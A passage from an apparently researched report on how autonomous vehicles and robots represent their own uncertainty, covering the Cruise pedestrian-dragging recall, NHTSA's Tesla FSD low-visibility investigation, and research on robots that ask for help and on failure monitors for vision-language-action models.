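Software that represented its own uncertainty would cover more cases. A person who was a few metres away a second ago is almost certainly still nearby, even if no sensor can find her. If the software had recorded her position as "unknown, probably within a few metres", it would have had a reason to wait, whatever the camera showed. Under Nayebi's theorem, a car needs this kind of memory when a child walks behind a van.

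Such a memory can also cause errors. In an earlier recall, Cruise described a robotaxi that ran into the back of a bus whose rear section blocked the robotaxi's view of the front section. The software based its prediction of the bus's movement on the predicted movement of the hidden front section, and wrongly calculated that the bus was still moving forward. The bus was slowing down, and the robotaxi braked too late. A system that remembers hidden objects therefore also has to lower its confidence about them the longer they stay hidden.

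According to Exponent, the software treated everything the car hit as a possible person unless it had identified a vehicle or other large object. Losing the label "pedestrian" therefore did not itself cause the dragging, because the software already had a cautious policy for uncertainty about what the car had hit. The uncertainty that mattered was about where the person was, and Exponent describes no similar policy for that.

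### A frontal impact classed as a side impact

The collision detection system used tracking data from just before contact to estimate whether an impact had occurred at the front, rear, left or right. The data placed the pedestrian beside the robotaxi, so the software recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had struck her. There was evidence against a side impact, because the left front wheel ran over her and set off the anti-lock brakes. According to notes from an interview with a remote operator, "you could see and hear the bumps".

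A causal model could have used this evidence by relating each possible collision to the traces it would leave. To take invented numbers, suppose tracking alone gives a 90% chance that the person is beside the car and a 10% chance that she is under it. Suppose the wheels register a jolt in 80% of cases where the car runs over someone and in 2% of side impacts. After a jolt, the chance that she is under the car rises to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.018), or about 82%.

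But even a 10% chance that someone was under the car would have been reason for the robotaxi to stay put. If dragging somebody is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, moving off is justified only when that chance is below 0.1%. The label "side impact" removed the information needed for this comparison. A measure of uncertainty would probably have been enough here without a causal model, provided it was well calibrated. If the tracker had given the wrong position a probability of 99.99%, the car would still have moved off.

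### The mislabelled lane and the pull-over rule

The software was designed to pull over into the outermost lane after a side impact. The robotaxi was already in that lane, with only a bicycle lane to its right, so the software could have ended the manoeuvre there. But its map mislabelled the lane's outer edge, so the software rejected the position and looked for another. Exponent lists this as a contributing factor.

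A causal model would have helped little with the map error, because even correct causal reasoning would have started from a false input. Comparing the map with the camera images might have exposed the error, as would better map data. Either could have prevented the dragging on this street, but only by luck, because the software would still have misjudged where the pedestrian was. Koopman argues that any such system must handle mapping errors because some are inevitable.

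The last failure was in the rule the software used to choose between pulling over and staying still. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the choice was based on who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop. The robotaxi requested help from remote staff, but it set off 0.05 seconds after stopping, without waiting for an answer. Staff connected within about five seconds, when it was already dragging the pedestrian.

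A much simpler rule would have prevented the dragging despite every earlier error: after hitting anything that might be a person, the car stays still until a human has looked. To follow this rule, the car only has to detect the collision, which the software did correctly, and doesn't have to know where the person is. Koopman recommends something close to it, and suspects that Cruise chose the quick pull-over because of public anger about robotaxis blocking streets. Cars following the simpler rule would block more lanes, sometimes after collisions that hurt nobody.

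The robotaxi stopped dragging the pedestrian because a runtime monitor detected that its left rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software registered as a malfunction. The pull-over might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The monitor was a crude measure of the car's uncertainty about its own condition, and it limited the harm even though the software never identified a person as the cause of the mismatch.

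### Does the accident count against explicit structure?

Advocates of end-to-end learning can point out that much of what failed was hand-written. Engineers chose the four impact locations and wrote the rule linking them to a response, and the map was explicit too. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident, so the software seems to have worked as designed. That design reduced a confusing event to one label. A single network that received the camera images, wheel speeds and jolts together would not have had to discard most of this information before choosing what to do.

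This is a good argument against assuming that explicit structure is safe, but a weaker one against causal models, because the pull-over rule was not a causal model. The rule linked a type of collision to an action. As far as the published accounts show, it had no variable for a person under the car, so it could not represent what moving would do to that person. An engineer who traced what would happen if the car moved after misclassifying a collision might have found the flaw, but only if they had treated a collision like this one as a real possibility.

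It is also unclear whether an end-to-end driver would have done better. Ordinary driving recordings contain almost no examples of what to do when someone is under the car, so a network would have little to imitate. Simulation could supply examples, but as with the muddy lens, someone would first have to think of the situation.

Explicit rules made the failure easier to diagnose. Exponent could identify the wrong classification and the response it triggered, and Cruise had a software update within a month. Engineers repairing an end-to-end network would probably have had to retrain it and then test whether its behaviour had changed. But the recalled software dated back to October 2021, so Cruise's engineers had been able to read the rule for nearly two years and still had not prevented the accident.

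### The recall and what it changed

Cruise filed the recall on 2 November 2023 for the software on all 950 affected driverless systems. It described the remedy as an update to the collision detection subsystem and stated that, with the update, the robotaxi would have stayed still after hitting the pedestrian. Cruise installed the update on its supervised test cars and promised to install it on the driverless cars before returning them to service. The recall covered only what a car does after a collision, not the failure to anticipate the collision in the next lane or the late braking.

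Cruise estimated that the old software would cause a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles, so the expected number of such collisions was between 0.05 and 0.5. Test cars would have to drive 30 million miles without such a collision to rule out even the higher rate, but a few runs on a test track with a dummy might have revealed the flaw.

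Cruise left the dragging out of its first report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* from the U.S. Attorney's Office.

NHTSA had meanwhile opened a wider investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) counts 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, three of which caused injuries. The car had taken evasive action in all five collisions. The agency closed the case in January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations.

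By May 2025 Zoox had a similar problem. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes an e-scooter rider who ran into a stopped robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox found that at very low speeds its software could lose track of a person lying right next to the car, and it updated all 270 affected vehicles. The company also said that a separate system detects impacts and notifies remote staff, but in the Cruise accident the car moved off before remote staff could intervene.

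## The US investigation of Tesla's driving software in poor visibility

Low sun, fog or dust can hide everything ahead of a car, and the danger is greater if the software does not detect the loss of visibility. Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating this problem in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite its name, FSD is a driver assistance system. It steers, accelerates and brakes using camera images alone, and the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary.

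### From four crashes to an engineering analysis

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes the four crashes that led to the investigation, each involving a Tesla that drove into sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One crash killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a step that Just Auto says the agency must take before it can pursue a recall.

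| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Tesla starts to drop radar and introduces software to detect degraded camera vision |
| 28 November 2023 | The fatal crash |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla reports the fatal crash to NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla starts work on an update to the detection software |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens its investigation: 4 crashes, about 2.4 million vehicles |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it: 9 crashes, about 3.2 million vehicles |
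| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla a request in 24 parts |
| 6 August 2026 | NHTSA gives Tesla until 23 September for eight of the answers |

NHTSA also shifted its investigation to FSD's ability to detect its own uncertainty. In 2024, the alleged defect was that FSD failed to detect or respond properly to poor visibility. By 2026, it was that FSD's degradation detection system, a kind of runtime monitor, failed to detect when the cameras could not see well and to warn the driver.

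NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found more crashes of this kind in Tesla's responses, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to Tesla's analysis, the updated detector might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA has concerns about both the original and updated detectors, and in March 2026 it still did not know when Tesla had installed the update or in which cars.

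The count of nine crashes may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. In its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), part of a separate audit, NHTSA says that many of Tesla's crash reports arrived several months or more after the crash. The count also does not show whether FSD is worse than human drivers in glare or fog, because that comparison would require the distance each has driven in those conditions. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode, but this does not separate fog from clear weather.

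NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) lists the eight postponed answers, including those on the individual crashes and on Tesla's software changes. NHTSA's published documents show no recall over the alleged defect up to that point. Tesla has kept changing the software in the meantime. Its December 2024 release notes for version 13.2.1 mention better camera cleaning and handling of blocked cameras. 试驾备忘录's *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (2026) reports that version 15 changed how FSD controls speed in bad weather, but this is weak evidence because the article is labelled as AI-generated.

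### How a camera system can notice that it sees badly

The simplest method is to examine the image. Pixels at maximum brightness contain no detail, and fog reduces the contrast between neighbouring areas. But a plain grey wall also has little contrast, so the car needs to compare what it sees with what it should see. Something is wrong if lane markings that are usually visible up to 60 metres ahead now fade out at 25, or if a tracked vehicle vanishes before it could have left the road.

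Engineers can also train a network on images labelled as glare, fog or dust. The network scores each new image, and the car treats its vision as degraded when the score exceeds a threshold. Tesla seems to use something like this. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks about two components named "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", including how much training data each had, how many examples showed fog, glare or dust, where Tesla set the threshold, and how often each component was right or wrong.

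The threshold is hard to choose because degraded vision is rare. Suppose it affects one minute of driving in 1,000, and a detector catches 95% of those minutes but also raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. Only about 9% of its alarms would be real. Raising the threshold might cut the false alarm rate to 0.1% but also reduce the share of degraded minutes caught to 70%. About 41% of alarms would then be real. Drivers dislike cars that slow down for no reason, so a manufacturer has a commercial reason to accept more misses. NHTSA has asked Tesla what it changed to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and what trade-offs it observed.

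### Why the network may stay confident

Driving networks do not reliably become less confident when their images get worse, which makes a separate detector more important. Many networks assign probabilities that add up to 1 across a fixed set of categories. If the categories are "vehicle", "pedestrian" and "empty road", none of them means "cannot tell". A patch of white glare has no wheels, edges or tail lights, and in ordinary training images most patches without those features are empty road or sky. The network may therefore rate the glare as empty road with 98% confidence. This would fit the crashes in which FSD never detected the vehicle ahead, though NHTSA has not said that it happened.

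An invented example shows the effect of failing to detect glare. Suppose another vehicle is within 60 metres of the car 20% of the time. The camera software detects 99% of these vehicles in clear air but only 30% in glare, and it never reports a vehicle that isn't there. The radar detects 95% in both conditions, but when the road is empty it reports a false echo 1% of the time. Its errors are independent of the camera's.

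| Evidence | Chance of a vehicle ahead |
|---|---|
| Clear air, camera finds nothing | 0.25% |
| Glare, camera finds nothing | 15% |
| Glare, camera and radar find nothing | 0.9% |
| Glare, camera finds nothing, radar gets an echo | 94% |

The camera's output is the same in all four rows. A car that doesn't detect the glare uses the estimate in the first row and drives on, although the true chance that a vehicle is there is 60 times higher. With a degradation detector, the car uses the second row, which gives it good reason to slow down, but the detector provides no information about whether a vehicle is there. Radar provides that information, so the car can use the third or fourth row.

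Extra sensors and a measure of the car's own uncertainty are therefore separate remedies, and a car can have either without the other. Cruise's robotaxi, for example, had laser sensors but no cautious policy for a pedestrian it could no longer locate.

### Slow down, warn, hand over or stop

The car's next action should depend mostly on how much time it has. Under the stopping formula from the muddy lens example, a car at 108 km/h on a dry road needs 71 metres to stop. If glare cuts its detection range to 40 metres, it should drive no faster than about 78 km/h. Braking to that speed at a moderate 3 m/s² takes nearly three seconds and 72 metres. During that time the car is driving too fast for its detection range, unless it anticipates the glare, for instance from the sun's position, and slows down beforehand.

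Whether engineers write such speed limits into the software or a neural network learns them from examples, the car needs to estimate how far it can currently see.

Handing control to the driver takes longer. If the driver needs 2.5 seconds to react, the car travels 75 metres before braking begins, and hard braking adds another 56. The alert therefore has to come when a stationary obstacle is 131 metres away, about 4.4 seconds before the car would hit it. That is far beyond the distance at which the camera can detect the obstacle in the glare, so the loss of visibility itself has to trigger the alert. An alert immediately before the crash is almost useless. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the time intervals from when an obscured area comes into view to recognition, alert and disengagement.

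The alert also has to get the driver's attention. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA wants to see the studies behind that decision. The driver may also be looking into the same sun or fog as the cameras.

Stopping can be dangerous too. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports two crashes in which Teslas with driver assistance engaged were stationary in live traffic lanes. Tesla redacted the reasons, and nothing public links the crashes to poor visibility, but they suggest that stopping is not always the safe response to uncertainty. On a motorway in fog, the car would do better to slow down gradually and leave the lane.

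### The dispute over cameras alone

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, defends the removal of radar by arguing that radar makes the combined signal worse. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which Musk conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision". But Musk said that no such radar existed when Tesla made the decision, and that ordinary radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. The article's author replied that high-definition radars were already available. The article also says that Tesla engineers reportedly warned Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes.

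Musk's argument has some force. Suppose the radar in the example gave false echoes from bridges and signs 20% of the time when the road was empty. In clear air, if the camera had found nothing, an echo would be real only about 1% of the time, so a car that braked for every echo would usually brake needlessly. In glare, the same echo would be real about 45% of the time. A car that accounted for this difference would mostly ignore such echoes in clear air and brake for them in glare. Even a poor radar would help this car, but only if the car could detect which condition it was in. So a degradation detector is necessary even with radar, and more important without it.

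Other manufacturers add radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness affects it less, but fog and dust scatter that light too. Radar uses much longer waves, which pass through fog with little loss.

Tesla has a different remedy for glare. It said in April 2025 that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation, according to the NHTSA document that closed the first phase of the investigation. The agency has since asked for a technical description of the capability, test results and a list of the cars that have it. Better use of the camera's measurements could plausibly recover detail in a bright image, but it could do much less in dense fog, where droplets scatter the light from the car ahead before it reaches the lens.

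During the first phase, Tesla also gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of relying on cameras alone, and has asked for the tests and communications behind it. An Electrek writer thinks the document almost certainly shows that radar catches what cameras miss, but that is a guess based on the title.

### Could the fleet teach the car when it sees badly?

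Tesla relies on the size of its fleet to deal with rare conditions. The company wrote in a post that its cars together drive half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 200 million miles a day. Tesla concludes that FSD can react safely to "whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". NHTSA has asked the company whether that statement is accurate.

There is a good case for learning self-uncertainty from such data. If the network first detects a parked van at 30 metres, the van must also have been there when the car was 60 metres away. The later image shows what the network missed in the earlier one, without anyone labelling it. With enough of these pairs, a network could learn how far its cameras detect vehicles in each kind of light, without an explicit theory of glare. NHTSA's documents do not show whether Tesla trains its detector this way.

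Copying how people drive would work less well. In fog, drivers slow down because they can't see well either, and a network could learn to do the same. In glare, a driver who lowers the sun visor may see well enough to keep going while the camera is nearly blind. The recordings would then pair washed-out images with normal speeds, and the network would learn not to slow down. Nguyen and colleagues found the same mismatch between the CARLA expert and its student, and more recordings would not remove it.

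According to a 2026 letter from Senator Markey's office, Tesla receives no automatic report when a crash is severe enough to destroy the car's communications. Because of this gap and the labelling problems that Tesla described to NHTSA, some of the most instructive failures may be missing from the fleet's data or hard to find in it.

### Supervised and driverless cars

Tesla's position is that the driver remains responsible. In an email enclosed with NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), the agency records that Tesla had emphasised its messages telling drivers that the car is not autonomous and that they must stay vigilant and in full control. On this view, FSD can be safe enough even if it sometimes fails to detect glare, because the driver can take over. NHTSA is concerned that drivers may not have known that FSD had reached its limits or that they had to intervene. In its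 latest request, the agency quotes Tesla as saying that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk as saying that it "can operate in all conditions".

A driverless car has no human driver to take over in poor visibility, so it must respond itself or refuse to start the trip. Tesla also runs a robotaxi service, whose fleet NHTSA put at about 1,000 vehicles in October 2026 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*), but the visibility investigation covers only the supervised system and its earlier beta version. In a separate letter in May 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla about the robotaxis in glare, fog, dust, rain and snow, including whether a car responds differently when conditions change partway through a ride (FOX 7 Austin, *Tesla's Austin 'Robotaxi' plan raises questions from U.S. safety agency*). Tesla requested confidential treatment when it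 answered further questions about the service that summer, and no public version was available, according to Bloomberg Government's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025).

Much about the supervised system is not public either. NHTSA has asked whether FSD recognises poor visibility from confidence scores, sensor status or something else, and which conditions it cannot recognise at all. The published documents do not contain the answers, or establish whether a low visibility estimate makes FSD drive more slowly or only triggers an alert. This matters for deciding what went wrong. If the detector missed the glare, Tesla needs a better detector or another sensor, but if it detected the glare and the car kept its speed, the fault lies in how the software responded.

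## Robots that measure their own uncertainty and ask for help

It is easier to test whether measuring uncertainty makes a machine safer with a kitchen robot arm than with a driver-assistance system. The arm can usually stop, ask for help and wait for an answer, while a driver-assistance system that can no longer detect the road in glare has only seconds to hand over control.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gave the first clear demonstration of robots that measure their own uncertainty and ask for help, using a method called KnowNo. The robots plan with a language model. If someone asks a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, the language model may confidently choose the metal bowl, which could start a fire. With KnowNo, the robot can ask which bowl the person means.

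### How KnowNo decides when to ask

The language model receives the instruction and a text description of the scene, then writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". It then prompts the model to pick a letter and uses the model's probabilities for the five letters as scores. Ren and colleagues score letters rather than whole sentences because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.

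These probabilities may be unreliable. A language model might give its favourite option 90% and be right only 60% of the time. KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers:

1. Collect N scenarios of the kind the robot will meet, and mark the right step in each.
2. Score each scenario as 1 minus the probability that the language model gave to the right step.
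3. Choose an acceptable error rate ε. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as the threshold q.
4. In a new scenario, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.
5. If exactly one option remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask a person.

With 99 examples and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because 100 × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 30%. If the plastic bowl gets 50% and the metal bowl 35%, the robot keeps both and asks for help. If the plastic bowl gets 80%, no other option can reach 30%, so the robot goes ahead.

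The method works because the new scenario is drawn in the same way as the 99 old ones. If we rank all 100 scores, the new one is equally likely to be in any position, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. If it is, the options the robot keeps include the right step. This argument holds even if the language model is poor, but a worse model leads to longer lists of options and more questions. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E, the planner still met its target but asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

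In a task with several steps, each action changes what the robot sees next, so the steps are not independent. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole sequences and score each sequence by its worst step.

KnowNo was tested on real robots against a simpler rule, which adds options in order of probability until their combined probability passes a set level. The simpler rule was tuned to plan correctly as often as KnowNo did.

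| Task | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen chores (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking for help nearly doubled the success rate in the sorting task. But the robot asked at least one question in 92% of trials, and a person who has to answer that often might prefer to sort the food alone. The researchers made the instructions ambiguous on purpose, so a robot in an ordinary home would probably ask less often.

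In the kitchen, the robot chose correctly 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of step, not the arm's movements. It also assumes that new scenarios come from the same distribution as the examples, that the text describes every relevant object, and that people answer correctly.

### What a 90% guarantee allows

The guarantee holds only on average over scenarios, which seriously limits its value for safety. Suppose 5% of a robot's instructions involve a hazard, such as metal in a microwave. If its list contains the right step for 94% of ordinary instructions but only 14% of hazardous ones, the robot still meets a 90% target overall.

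Engineers could calibrate the hazardous cases separately, but they would have to know in advance which cases those are and collect enough of them. With N examples, the method cannot certify an error rate below 1/(N + 1) unless it keeps every option, in which case the robot always asks. The minimum is therefore 99 examples for an error rate of 1% and 999,999 for one error in a million. Similarly, the lower the failure rate engineers want to demonstrate by test-driving a car, the more miles they have to drive.

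The 90% is also an average over possible sets of examples. With 99 examples, the true rate varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a stricter threshold so that the target would hold for 99% of the sets they might have drawn.

A hazard missing from the text description is worse, because the procedure has no way to detect it. If the description reads "plastic bowl" but the bowl has a metal rim, the language model may assign a 95% probability to the option of microwaving it, and the robot will then do so without asking.

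### Disagreement among networks

A robot that plans by predicting physical consequences has no short list of options to score, so engineers often measure its uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Training penalises all the networks for the same errors, so they end up making similar predictions where there is plenty of data. Their predictions tend to differ where data is scarce, because training does little to constrain them there.

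Some of the spread in predictions reflects chance in the world, so the measure has to separate the two. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, have each network predict an average outcome and a spread around it. They pool the predictions, compute the entropy H of the result (a measure of how spread out it is), and subtract the average entropy of the individual predictions:

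u = H(pooled prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

Their version of this formula gives u = ln 2 − ln(1 + e^(−d²/4σ²)) for two networks whose predictions have the same standard deviation σ and averages that differ by d. Suppose the networks predict how far a block will slide, and their averages differ by 2 cm. If each prediction has a standard deviation of 1 cm, u is about 0.38. If each has a standard deviation of 4 cm, u is about 0.03, because a 2 cm gap is small compared with the random variation that both networks predict.

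### Treating unfamiliar futures as failures

Seo and colleagues use this measure in a latent safety filter, a program that sits between the robot's motors and its controller, which can be a neural network or a human operator. The filter uses a learned world model that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how an action will change that state. A classifier trained on labelled failures gives each state a safety margin, which is negative for failures such as a fallen tower.

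For each state, the filter then computes V, the smallest margin the robot would reach from there if it always took the safest action. V is the lower of the current margin and the best V the robot can reach next. A negative V means the robot can no longer avoid failure. If a proposed action would lead to a state where V is near or below zero, the filter replaces it with the safest action.

V is only as accurate as the world model's predictions. In one test, Seo and colleagues trained a world model for a simulated car without any examples of the car entering a forbidden area. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that area, it wrongly showed the car jumping to a safe place. A filter trained on such predictions would treat the area as harmless.

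Their filter, UNISafe, treats any imagined step with u above a threshold as a failure, just like a collapsed tower. The measure has to apply to the step as well as the state it leads to, because the state after the jump looks familiar. In another test with the simulated car, where the training data contained no failures, UNISafe recognised 95% of unsafe states, compared with 56% for a filter that checked only how familiar the imagined state looked.

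Seo and colleagues also set their threshold with conformal prediction. For a robot arm playing Jenga, they held out 30 recorded runs and found, for each run, the level of u that 90% of its steps stayed below. They set the threshold at the 28th smallest of these 30 levels. This limits how often the filter mistakes familiar steps for unfamiliar ones, but doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar steps it catches.

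To test the filter on the real arm, 50 sequences of movements that had previously made the tower collapse were replayed. With UNISafe, 8% of the attempts failed, compared with 82% for the same kind of filter without the measure of uncertainty. This is the strongest evidence in this group of experiments that measuring uncertainty can prevent physical failures, although the tower was arranged almost as it had been in training.

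A simulated task shows the downside of the extra safety. A robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one, from each of 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with ignorance and chance mixed together | 54% | 18% | 28% |

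The last version failed slightly less often but left more than a quarter of attempts unfinished, because it also avoided steps that were merely unpredictable. The result also depends on the controller. UNISafe cut failures from 44% to 15% with a controller trained by imitation, but unfinished attempts rose from 4% to 28% and successes only from 52% to 57%.

In another of these experiments, Seo and colleagues started with data from 1,000 careful drives of the simulated car around an obstacle, then added random drives, some of which hit it. Without the random drives, the filter that used uncertainty separated safe from unsafe states with a balanced accuracy of 84%, while the filter without it did no better than guessing. With 500 random drives, both reached 97%. Advocates of scale can cite this result, because enough data made the measure of uncertainty unnecessary in this small simulated world.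 But nearly 7% of the larger dataset showed the car inside the obstacle, and nobody can collect such data with real pedestrians.

If even the safest available action has u above the threshold, Seo and colleagues recommend that the robot halt and ask for human help. They also warn that a prediction can be wrong in familiar conditions. The ensemble works on the compressed state, so if compression discards a detail, every network in the ensemble lacks it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues similarly point out in their survey *Towards Safe World Models* that a state can contain everything needed for the task and still lack what is needed for safety. For example, two mugs may look identical when one holds cold water and the other boiling water. All the networks may then agree, correctly, on where the mug will go without representing the danger to a person sitting there.

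### Uncertainty in predicted video

Some newer world models predict the future as video. They are usually too large for engineers to train several copies and compare their predictions. In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead train a small additional network that uses the video model's internal activations to estimate the probability that each small part of the predicted picture is accurate.

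They train it with penalties that are lowest on average when its stated probabilities match how often its predictions are accurate. One is (q − y)², where q is the stated probability and y is 1 if that part of the picture is accurate and 0 if it is not. If a certain kind of prediction is accurate 70% of the time, always stating 100% gives an average penalty of 0.30, while always stating 70% gives 0.21, the lowest possible.

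In one prediction, a green object appeared from nowhere in the robot's gripper, and the method marked that region as uncertain. Overall, though, its confidence was only weakly related to the actual error, with a correlation of −0.37 for one version and −0.17 for another, where −1 would be perfect. A method can be well calibrated and still not very informative. If 90% of all picture regions are accurate, a network that assigns 90% confidence to every region is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which regions to distrust.

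Mei and colleagues also recorded 50 robot runs with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects or grippers. In the examples they show, uncertainty rose where the video went wrong. They state that the theoretical guarantee of calibration holds only within the training distribution.

*CaliBench* (2026) tested six leading video models on nine scenes with known odds, including a roulette wheel, by generating many videos of each scene and counting the outcomes. The models' videos concentrated on a few outcomes instead of reproducing the true spread. If a model never generates the future in which the cup falls, drawing more samples will not help a planner find it.

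### Failure detectors for large robot policies

Many current robots run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Researchers have built separate monitors that run alongside them. One influential monitor, SAFE, uses a small network that reads the VLA's internal activations at every step and scores how likely the attempt is to fail. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two scores and raises an alarm if either is too high. One score detects many failures in which the robot behaves dangerously, and the other can warn before the robot starts moving erratically.

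Conformal prediction usually sets the alarm threshold. *FailureSpot* (2026), for example, calibrates the threshold on successful attempts and varies it during the task, because scores are higher at some moments even when the attempt is going well. A threshold set this way limits false alarms but not missed failures, which matter more for safety.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, criticise earlier detectors for being calibrated only on successful attempts, and calibrate their own on failed attempts as well. The user sets a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures that the detector must catch before they happen. The researchers train the detector on the moments leading up to a failure, because a network trained on data from after a failure learns to recognise a dropped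 cup rather than one that is about to drop.

On tasks like those used for calibration, both limits held in every run that the method certified, compared with 57–71% of runs for other detectors. On new tasks, the limit on false alarms held in 40–86% of certified runs, compared with 0–21% for the others. This is a large improvement, but the method still exceeded its guaranteed limit in 14–60% of certified runs.

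Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, try to prepare a detector for such changes by adding distracting objects and reworded instructions to its training and calibration data. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On a real robot running one VLA, SAFE scored 0.41 and SAFECAST scored 0.54, but a rule that always predicted failure scored 0.73 because the robot failed in more than half of its attempts. With another VLA, SAFECAST beat that rule, 0.81 to 0.77. These figures are averages over nine threshold settings, and a well-chosen setting might do better, but they do not suggest that the detectors are ready to protect people.

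### The price of a false alarm

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) used simulation to calculate how many false alarms a robot can tolerate if every alarm makes it stop, reset the scene and start again. They assigned a penalty of 1 to a reset and 0.1 to a typical successful attempt. One of their vision-language-action models (VLAs) failed in about 14% of attempts, always by running out of time, and each of these failures carried a penalty of 0.23.

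A perfect detector would stop each of these attempts at the start and save the 0.23. A false alarm adds about 1.3 for the reset and completing the task from the beginning. The savings from stopping one failure therefore offset 0.17 false alarms. Since there are about 6.3 successful attempts for every failure, the detector breaks even at a false-alarm rate of 0.17/6.3, or about 2.8%. This break-even rate was between 2.0% and 3.3% across the two main VLAs and different assumptions about timing.

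Actual monitors catch fewer failures, and catch them later, so they must raise even fewer false alarms to be worth using. A simple monitor that measures the time since the robot's hand last moved noticeably caught 88% of one VLA's failures and 52% of the other's. The researchers set its threshold for 5% false alarms, but in testing it produced about 7% with both VLAs. A monitor modelled on SAFE, with the same target, produced 26.5%. On the two main VLAs, none of the monitors did clearly better than never intervening. On deliberately weakened VLAs, which failed more often, the SAFE-style monitor did better than never intervening in three of six evaluations.

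The calculation leaves out injury and damage, which a safety monitor is meant to prevent. Suppose each failure also causes damage equivalent to five resets, and stopping at the start prevents it. By the same calculation, a detector that catches every failure could then raise false alarms in up to about 40% of successful attempts and still be worth using. A monitor that is useless on a robot stacking blocks could therefore be well worth having on one that carries hot soup past a child.

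But people may not behave as the calculation assumes. Someone who has answered 20 pointless questions may approve the 21st without reading it, and KnowNo's guarantee then no longer holds. Stopping can also be dangerous, as Ma and colleagues warn in their proposal for a risk-informed world model.

An alarm must also come early enough to act on. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the simulator's state at regular intervals during 66 failed attempts and restarted from each saved point many times. In only 14 of the 66, the robot had a reasonable chance of success from at least one saved point if it just continued. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also run a short recovery routine (pause, release the object, pull back). In those 34, the last point from which the robot could still recover was typically step 64 of 220. The simple monitor's alarm came at step 133 on average.

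### Do these methods need causal structure?

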